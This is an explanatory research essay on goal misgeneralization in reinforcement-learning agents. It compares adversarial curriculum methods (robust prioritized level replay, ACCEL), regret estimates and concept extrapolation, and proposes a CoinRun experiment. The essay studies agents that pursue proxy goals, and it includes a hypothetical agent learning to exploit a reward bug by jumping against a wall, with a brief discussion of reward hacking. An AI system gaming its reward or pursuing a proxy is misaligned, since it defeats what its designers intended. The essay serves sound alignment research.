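Researchers first developed these adversaries to make agents more skilled. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) presents several under the name unsupervised environment design, in which a program adapts the training levels to the agent as it learns. Jiang argues that random sampling isn't enough because the chance of drawing a particular useful level shrinks as the space of possible levels grows. In a car-racing game, for example, random generation produced tracks with few sharp turns. An adversary that kept the most challenging of these ended up with a set closer to human-designed tracks.

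Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two of these methods. Robust prioritized level replay maintains a buffer, a stored set of 4,096 levels, and alternates at random between two kinds of cycle:

- In a generating cycle, it draws 256 new levels from the ordinary level generator, lets the agent play them and estimates the agent's regret in each. The levels with the highest regret go into the buffer. The agent's network does not change.
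- In a replay cycle, it picks levels from the buffer, favoring those with high regret, and trains the agent on them with PPO. It then updates the regret estimates. As the agent improves in a level, the estimate falls, and other levels take that level's place.

There are about two generating cycles for every replay cycle, so the agent trains on only a selection of the levels it plays.

The other method, ACCEL (adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels), adds an editing cycle after each replay cycle. It copies the levels that the agent has just replayed, makes 12 small random changes to each copy, and estimates the agent's regret on the edited copies. Those with high regret enter the buffer, where ACCEL can later copy them again, so a single useful level can produce many similar ones.

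All methods trained the agent for the same number of steps, but the extra play needed to score levels roughly doubled the running time. In the two cheese games, a run took about 80 minutes instead of 40.

By the earlier estimate, domain randomization draws about 1.56 million levels in a run of 200 million training steps, and ACCEL draws about the same number from the generator. At α = 0.001%, the smallest nonzero share the team tried, each method draws about 16 distinguishing levels. Under domain randomization, the agent trains on each one for one cycle and never sees it again. ACCEL can return to them throughout training and fill much of its buffer with variants. It raises both the number of distinguishing levels and their share of the agent's practice, so its success doesn't show which matters more.

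### Two ways to estimate regret

To calculate regret, the adversary needs the best possible return in a level, which is usually unknown. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two estimates.

The max-latest estimate of regret is the highest return the agent has ever achieved in the level minus its current average return. It works in any game, but it depends on luck. In the maze with the cheese moved, suppose the mouse wanders into the cheese once by the shortest route and otherwise goes to the corner. The highest return is 0.9 and the average is close to 0, so the estimate is nearly right. If the mouse has never reached the cheese, the highest return is 0 and the estimated regret is also 0, as it would be in a useless level with the cheese walled in.

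The oracle-latest estimate replaces the highest return so far with the true maximum, which a separate program calculates for each level. In the cheese games, this program finds the shortest path to the cheese. In keys and chests, it checks 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests. A designer can write such a program without knowing the proxy, but must know the game and the intended goal. It may be impossible to write one for much more complicated games. The team included this estimate to simulate a better estimator than is now available in practice.

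### Results in the three games

In the game with the cheese in the corner, both methods worked at α = 1% with either estimate, while domain randomization needed about 10%. Some combinations still worked at lower shares. ACCEL with the true maximum was the most reliable, and kept agents from learning the wrong goal in all three games at every share above zero, down to 0.001%. Level replay with the max-latest estimate was the least robust overall.

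As the theory predicts, the adversaries succeeded by choosing distinguishing levels more often than the generator supplied them. They did so in both cheese games whichever estimate they used, but in keys and chests only with the true maximum. Distinguishing levels made up a smaller share of their choices as α fell, because an adversary that rarely receives such levels has few to keep.

The dish game is a good test of whether the search depends on why the agent prefers the proxy. The extra input channels for the dish misled agents under domain randomization, but the adversaries raised the share of distinguishing levels about as much with these channels as without them, and the resulting agents did about as well. A designer who relies on search therefore needs to know less about which features the network learns easily.

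In keys and chests, ACCEL with the max-latest estimate did worse than domain randomization. Distinguishing levels have ten keys and only three chests, so an agent seldom earns a high return in one by chance. Suppose an agent wastes so much time on keys that it has never opened more than one chest in a certain level, although it could open three. Its best and average returns are both about 1, so the estimate shows almost no regret when the true regret is about 2, and the adversary passes over the level the agent most needs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think that editing levels made the problem worse, because biased estimates misled ACCEL more than they misled level replay.

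This weakness isn't specific to one game, because an adversary using the max-latest estimate can recognize a distinguishing level only if the agent sometimes achieves the intended goal there by accident. The more consistently an agent pursues its proxy, the less often that happens. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a second agent to estimate the best return, or using a value network's predictions. The second agent might help if it explored differently, but it would miss the same levels if it learned the same proxy.

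### What the edits have to be able to change

At α = 0, level replay has no distinguishing levels to keep. ACCEL could in principle create some, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared four versions of ACCEL that make different edits. The table describes these versions for the game with the cheese in the corner. A "small edit" adds or removes a wall or moves the mouse's starting position.

| Version | Edits to each copied level | Can it create distinguishing levels at α = 0? |
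|---|---|---|
| Identity (used in the main experiments) | 12 small edits | No |
| Constant | 11 small edits, then one that puts the cheese in a random square with probability α and in the corner otherwise | No |
| Binomial | 12 edits, each with a 1-in-12 chance of placing the cheese as in the constant version | No |
| Unrestricted | 11 small edits, then one that puts the cheese in a random square | Yes |

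Only the unrestricted version worked at α = 0. It filled its buffer with distinguishing levels regardless of what the generator supplied or which regret estimate it used.

Among the other three, the identity version did best, the binomial version came second and the constant version did worst. The identity version did best even though it is the only one that never moves the cheese. When α is small, the constant version nearly always puts the cheese back in the corner, so it removes the useful feature of any distinguishing level it copies. The identity version keeps the cheese where it is and varies everything around it. The binomial version leaves the cheese in place in about 35% of its copies.

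Search can therefore replace knowledge of the proxy, but only if the generator or the edits can produce levels that separate the goals. If neither ever moves the cheese out of the corner, the adversary will never find a level in which the corner-seeking agent has regret. The same limit applied when Abdel Sadek and colleagues restricted the cheese in the generator's distinguishing levels to a small region around the corner. The adversaries raised the share of those levels, but this corrected the agent's goal only in some cases.

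Part of the case for general variety still holds, because someone has to make the goal vary independently of its surroundings. For the imaginary assistant that learned to book restaurants for Alice, the simulator would have to be able to close the restaurants.

The success of the unrestricted version is also weaker evidence for search than it seems. A generator that places the cheese in a random square already makes almost every level distinguishing, so a designer who can write the unrestricted edit could put the same rule into the generator and do without an adversary. Search adds most when distinguishing levels are possible but rare, as they are at α = 0.001%. In keys and chests, the unrestricted edit chooses with equal probability between the two kinds of level that the researchers had defined with the proxy in mind. An edit that changed the number of keys or chests by one would have been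 a harder and more informative test.

### Why low return is the wrong signal

An adversary could avoid estimating the best possible return by choosing levels where the agent scores badly. The matching objective, maximin expected value, is to find the policy with the highest return under the worst distribution of levels. This seems reasonable because a corner-seeking mouse scores 0 when the cheese has moved.

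But the mouse also scores 0 when the cheese is walled in, as does every other policy. If the adversary can choose such a level, every policy has a worst-case return of 0, so a policy that ignores the cheese does as well as any other on this measure. As the agent learns to reach moved cheese, its score on those levels rises, and the adversary switches to the impossible levels, where the score stays at 0.

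Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this by replacing the regret estimate with the agent's average return, so that the adversary kept the levels with the lowest returns. In the corner game, around 80% of the levels in the buffer were unsolvable for most values of α, compared with about 18% of the ordinary levels from the generator. The agents failed to learn the intended goal and did badly even with the cheese in its usual corner, probably because they rarely received any reward. The regret-based adversaries quickly dropped unsolvable levels, because the best possible return on those levels is 0 and an agent can't fall short of that.

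### When the reward is wrong in rare levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward function is correct on distinguishing levels. If it is wrong there, a search for high regret can miss the problem or make it worse.

Suppose a programmer had written CoinRun's reward as 10 points for reaching the right-hand end, because the coin is always there in the usual levels. Nobody would notice a difference in those levels. In a level with the coin moved, an agent that ran to the end would still get all 10 points. Its regret would be 0, so the adversary would have no reason to choose that level.

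Now suppose the programmer wrote a reward for taking the coin, but a bug gives 20 points for jumping against a certain wall in a few unusual levels. An agent that takes the coin there has a regret of about 10. The adversary would collect those levels, ACCEL would make more of them, and the agent would learn to jump against the wall. With random sampling, the bug might have been too rare to affect what the agent learned.

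*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) studies training in which the reward function only approximates the true objective. In that paper, "proxy" means the reward function itself, whereas the corner and the dish are proxies that agents pursued even though the reward was correct. A designer may face both problems at once, and a method that relies on the reward in rare levels addresses only the second.

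*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) also makes this distinction. Even a perfectly optimized system can violate a requirement, either because the measure of success doesn't penalize the violation enough or because the training data gives too little weight to the situations where the requirement matters. In the paper's example, a driving program can improve its average score by predicting ordinary trajectories more accurately, even as it responds worse to rare hazards. Searching for high regret gives rare situations more weight but doesn't change the measure of success.

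Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose replacing the single measure with many requirements, each with its own measure, set of situations and passing threshold. A system then can't make up for hitting an obstacle by doing better at routine driving. They would also test the system on requirements left out of training. But people still have to choose requirements that capture what they want, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge is an open problem.

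An agent might also see distinguishing levels without receiving any reward in them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried this in *CoinRun* with an algorithm called ACE (algorithm for concept extrapolation). Their agent first trained on levels with the coin at the end. It then explored 50 unrewarded levels with the coin in random places. It moved mainly to the right and recorded images from the first 50 time steps of each level. ACE compared these images with those from the rewarded levels and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin.

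The researchers then made two agents. A "prudent" agent maximized the average of the two candidates. The other trained for another 100,000 steps with the correct candidate as its reward. A person could choose that candidate by looking at an image representing each one, which would provide one bit of information. Armstrong and colleagues compared these agents with a standard agent, trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end, and with a simple script that moved right and jumped at random. They tested the agents on 50,000 levels with the coin moved.

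| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Script that always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after the human choice | 71.70% |

The script's score shows how often an agent picks up the coin just because it is in the way. The standard agent beat the script by less than 4 percentage points, and better obstacle avoidance might explain the whole difference. The ACE agent beat the script by 16 points and sometimes turned back for a coin it had passed, which the standard agent did not do. Still, the ACE agent missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. ACE is a proprietary algorithm that the paper describes only in outline, so other researchers can't easily check how it produced the two candidates.

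Armstrong and colleagues describe their result as solving the CoinRun problem without new reward information, though the agent still needed levels that separated the coin from the end of the level, and the best result also needed a person to say which of the two was the goal. Fifty unrewarded levels and one human choice are much easier to obtain than thousands of rewarded levels. But the person could choose correctly only because ACE had already produced a candidate that matched the intended goal.

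## Measuring the two effects apart

Nobody can yet say how much the number of levels (N) and the distinguishing share (α) each contribute to an agent's goal, because the main studies varied one and held the other fixed. An experiment could vary both in the same game, but it would need a way to measure an agent's goal that doesn't depend on how well the agent plays.

### What each study varied

| Study and game | Number of levels (N) | How often the goals came apart | What the team scored |
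|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues, CoinRun | 100 to 16,000, and unlimited | Never (α = 0) | Levels completed |
| Cobbe and colleagues, Procgen | 100 to 100,000 | Never in CoinRun and Ninja | Return |
| Hilton and colleagues, CoinRun | 100 to 100,000 | Never | Levels completed, interpretable features |
| Langosco and colleagues, CoinRun | 100,000 | α of 0, 2% and higher | Capability failures and missed coins |
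| Langosco and colleagues, cheese maze | 100,000 | Cheese in a region of size 1 to 16 | Performance with the cheese anywhere |
| Shah and colleagues, CoinRun | Almost 100 million | Coin in a narrower or wider stretch of the level | Coins collected |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, three gridworlds | Unlimited | α of 0, 0.001% to 10%, and 100% | Return under the intended goal and the proxy |

A few searches turned up no study that varied both N and α on one game, which doesn't mean that none exists.

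Combining the rows of this table would not fill the gap, because similar games can lead agents to different goals. In the yellow-line maze, Langosco and colleagues' agent usually chose the object with the right color over the one with the right shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that shape usually mattered more than color for agents trained to reach colored shapes in 8×8 mazes. So a difference between an N study on one game and an α study on another could come from the games.

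### Scoring skill and goal on different levels

Each agent needs two scores, one for skill and one for the goal it pursues. Langosco and colleagues measured capability failures on levels like those in training, and counted missed coins on levels where the coin was placed at random. When the number of training levels varies, the skill score should also come from levels the agent hasn't seen, or an agent that has memorized 500 levels will look more skilled than it is.

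The goal score is harder to get right, because a run shows the agent's goal only if the agent could have reached either target. An agent that dies at the first saw might have been heading for the coin or the end of the level. An agent that takes a coin in its path might also have been heading for either, since taking the coin ends the episode. For the same reason, Langosco and colleagues left out runs in the yellow-line maze that forced the agent through the red line.

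In each run, Brown and Young recorded which of two objects the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. They ran 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs of objects, so they could tell a weak preference from poor navigation. To check whether an agent's choices were consistent, they used three-quarters of the pairs to give every object a score, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right about 90% of the time, so choices between two objects measure something stable about an agent, at least in these mazes.

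In CoinRun, leaving out failed runs removes most, but not all, of the effect of skill. Suppose two agents ignore the coin and run for the end of the level. A level has ten equal stretches. The weaker agent survives each stretch with probability 0.96, and the stronger one with probability 0.998. The coin is equally likely to lie at the end of any stretch, and half the time it is in the agent's path.

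| | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that would reach the end if no coin were in the way | 66% | 98% |
| Runs that miss the coin and reach the end | 33% | 49% |
| The same, as a share of runs that reach either target | 45% | 50% |
| The same, using only levels that the agent can complete | 50% | 50% |

The agents have the same goal, but the second row makes the weaker one look much better, and the third row still favors it slightly. An agent has to survive only half the level to hit a coin halfway along, but the whole level to reach the end, so runs that hit the coin make up too large a share of a weak agent's successes.

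To remove this bias, an experimenter can run the agent on each test level with the coin in its usual place, keep the levels it completes, and then move the coin. Comparisons between agents should use levels that all of them can complete, because otherwise the stronger agents would also face harder levels.

The coin must also be reachable after it is moved. Cobbe and colleagues believe that agents can complete more than 99% of the levels in each Procgen game, but that estimate covers only the standard coin position. An agent trained with the coin in a random place in every level could be used to check this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used their α = 1 agents similarly, to estimate the highest return to expect on a test set with some unsolvable levels.

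### Coins that the agent hits by accident

The goal score also needs a baseline, because an agent running to the right hits many coins by chance. Langosco and colleagues used the rate at which an agent would hit an invisible coin. There is evidence that an agent is at least partly pursuing the coin only if it hits the coin more often than this baseline, as their agents did even at α = 0.

The raw score can be misleading without a baseline. The standard agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained got 59.13% of the moved coins, but their script, which ignored the coin, got 55.50%, so a score above 50% doesn't show that an agent pursues the coin more often than not.

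One way to correct for accidents is to calculate

s = (v − h)/(1 − h),

where v is the proportion of levels in which the agent gets a visible coin and h is the proportion in which it would hit an invisible one. The result, s, is the proportion of otherwise missed coins that the agent collects because it can see them. With the script's score as h, the standard agent has an s of 8%. The best agent in the same experiment, which got 71.70% of the coins, has an s of 36%.

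Even 8% is probably too high, because a trained agent survives longer than the script and so hits more coins by accident. If the standard agent would have hit 58% of invisible coins, its s would be under 3%. The right value of h is the rate at which the same agent hits the coin on the same levels when the coin is hidden from view.

The raw score also doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. Armstrong and colleagues show one level in which the standard agent jumps against the end wall with the coin behind it, and another in which it stays on the left near some monsters and never gets past them. Both count as missed coins, but Langosco and colleagues would class the second as a capability failure. The two teams' scores also aren't comparable. Armstrong and colleagues say in a footnote that their score is quite different from the earlier one, and that a member of the earlier team confirmed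 the two teams used different baselines.

### A two-way experiment on CoinRun

CoinRun suits the experiment because researchers have already varied N and α in it, though separately. Suppose an experimenter trains agents on 500, 10,000 or 100,000 levels, moves the coin in 0, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of them, and gives each agent 200 million steps, or 2 million episodes at about 100 steps per episode. The table shows how many training levels have a moved coin.

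| Training levels | Plays of each level | α = 0 | α = 0.1% | α = 1% | α = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4,000 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 5 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 20 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

A given level should have the same platforms, obstacles and artwork in every cell, with only the coin's position changing. In the cell with 500 levels and α = 0.1%, half the agents can train on one level with a moved coin and half on none.

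Two pairs of cells have equal numbers of distinguishing levels but different shares. In the first pair, a set of 10,000 levels at 1% and a set of 100,000 at 0.1% both contain 100 distinguishing levels. In the second, a set of 10,000 at 10% and a set of 100,000 at 1% both contain 1,000. If the share matters apart from the number, the agents within a pair should end up with different goals.

The experimenter should mix in the moved coins from the start of training. Training one agent at α = 0 and then training copies of it further in each cell would take less compute, but it would test how easily an agent gives up a goal it already has. Brown and Young trained agents to reach one object and then another, and found that preferences from the first stage persisted after the second.

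Agents trained in the same way can end up with different goals, so each cell needs many agents. Suppose s varies between them with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With 4 agents per cell, the number Cobbe and colleagues used to study training-set size in Procgen, an experimenter could reliably detect only differences of about 30 points or more between two cells. With 20, the minimum falls to about 13 points. More test levels wouldn't help much, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of agents.

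Training 20 agents in each of 12 cells takes 240 runs. Langosco and colleagues report about 30 hours per run on one graphics processor, so all 240 would take about 7,200 hours. The easy version of Procgen, with 25 million steps, takes only about 3 hours per run, but an agent trained on 100,000 levels would then play each level only two or three times.

A pilot study should come first, because these values of α may miss the range in which the agent's goal changes. If 0.1% were enough to make agents pursue the coin in CoinRun, as 2% was, agents in both matched pairs would pursue it, and the comparison would be uninformative.

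### What the results would mean

The next table gives the expected change in s under three simple accounts. Only the total number of levels matters in the first, only the share of distinguishing levels in the second, and only the number of distinguishing levels in the third.

| Comparison | Total levels matter | Share matters | Number of distinguishing levels matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 to 100,000 levels at α = 0 | Rises | No change | No change |
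| 500 to 100,000 levels at α = 1% | Rises | No change | Rises |
| α from 0 to 10% with 100,000 levels | No change | Rises | Rises |
| 10,000 levels at 1% against 100,000 at 0.1% | Higher with 100,000 | Higher with 10,000 | Equal |

The sweep by Langosco and colleagues already covers much of the third comparison. Moving more coins improved the agents' goals at a fixed N, so the total number of levels can't be all that matters. The first comparison would show whether it has any effect. A clear rise in s at α = 0 would be important evidence that extra levels can make the coin a more likely goal even when the reward never favors it over the end of the level.

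If s stayed near zero at α = 0 and rose steeply in the other columns as N grew, more levels would help only if the generator sometimes separated the goals. A designer would then need to change the generator before drawing more levels.

The case for broad variety needs its own test, since drawing more levels from the same generator doesn't add any new features. Two extra experiments would help:

- Keep 100,000 levels and α = 0, but give some agents levels with a single background and set of artwork, and others the full range. A difference in s would show that variety affects which goal is easy to learn.
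- Ask several designers to make the CoinRun generator more varied, without telling them about the end-of-level proxy. Then measure α in the levels they produce and s in agents trained on them. If most of the designers moved the coin without prompting, general variety would have separated the goals without anyone aiming to.

### Other explanations to rule out

Agents trained on few levels may not play well enough to reveal their goals. OpenAI reported that agents needed 500 to 1,000 training levels in all the Procgen games before they could generalize to new ones, so the smallest training sets here are at the edge of that range. Testing only on levels the agents can complete corrects for this, but it may leave mostly easy, short levels.

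Moving the coin also changes how the agent spends its training time. An episode is about half as long as usual when the agent takes a coin halfway along, but lasts 1,000 steps, about ten times the usual length, when it misses the coin and waits at the wall. At α = 10%, an agent that misses half the moved coins would spend about 35% of its training steps in those failed episodes. It would play 1.4 million episodes instead of 2 million, and so get less practice at everything else. A limit of 200 steps in every cell would cut that share to about 10% and usually leave the agent enough time to turn back for the coin.

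Moving the coin may also make a level easier or harder for reasons unrelated to separating the two goals. As a control, the experimenter could move the end wall along with the coin, so the level ends just behind it. The coins would be in the same positions and successful runs would be about as long, but running to the end would still earn the full reward. If agents trained on these shortened levels pursued the coin as often as agents trained with only the coin moved, the separation of the two goals could not be the cause.

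An agent might also memorize the distinguishing levels as exceptions. Cobbe and colleagues mention earlier work in which agents memorized a large number of generated mazes. An agent with 500 levels at α = 10% would play each of its 50 moved-coin levels 4,000 times. To detect memorization, the experimenter can compare s on the moved-coin levels from training with s on new ones. An agent that collects nearly every moved coin in the training levels, but collects those in new levels only by accident, has learned where the training coins are.

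Memorization affects the matched pairs as well. An agent trained on 10,000 levels at 1% plays each of its 100 distinguishing levels about 200 times, compared with 20 times for an agent trained on 100,000 levels at 0.1%, so the smaller set is easier to memorize. If agents trained on the smaller set still did better on new levels, that would be strong evidence that something besides the number of distinguishing levels matters.

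It wouldn't show whether the share itself was responsible, because at a fixed number of steps, a share ten times as large also gives agents ten times as much practice with moved coins, or 20,000 episodes instead of 2,000. The experimenter could train some agents on the larger set for 2 billion steps, so that they also got 20,000 such episodes. Each run would take about 300 hours. If these agents caught up, the amount of practice or the longer training would explain the difference. If they still ran past the coin, the ordinary levels would probably be reinforcing the proxy, and the share itself would matter.
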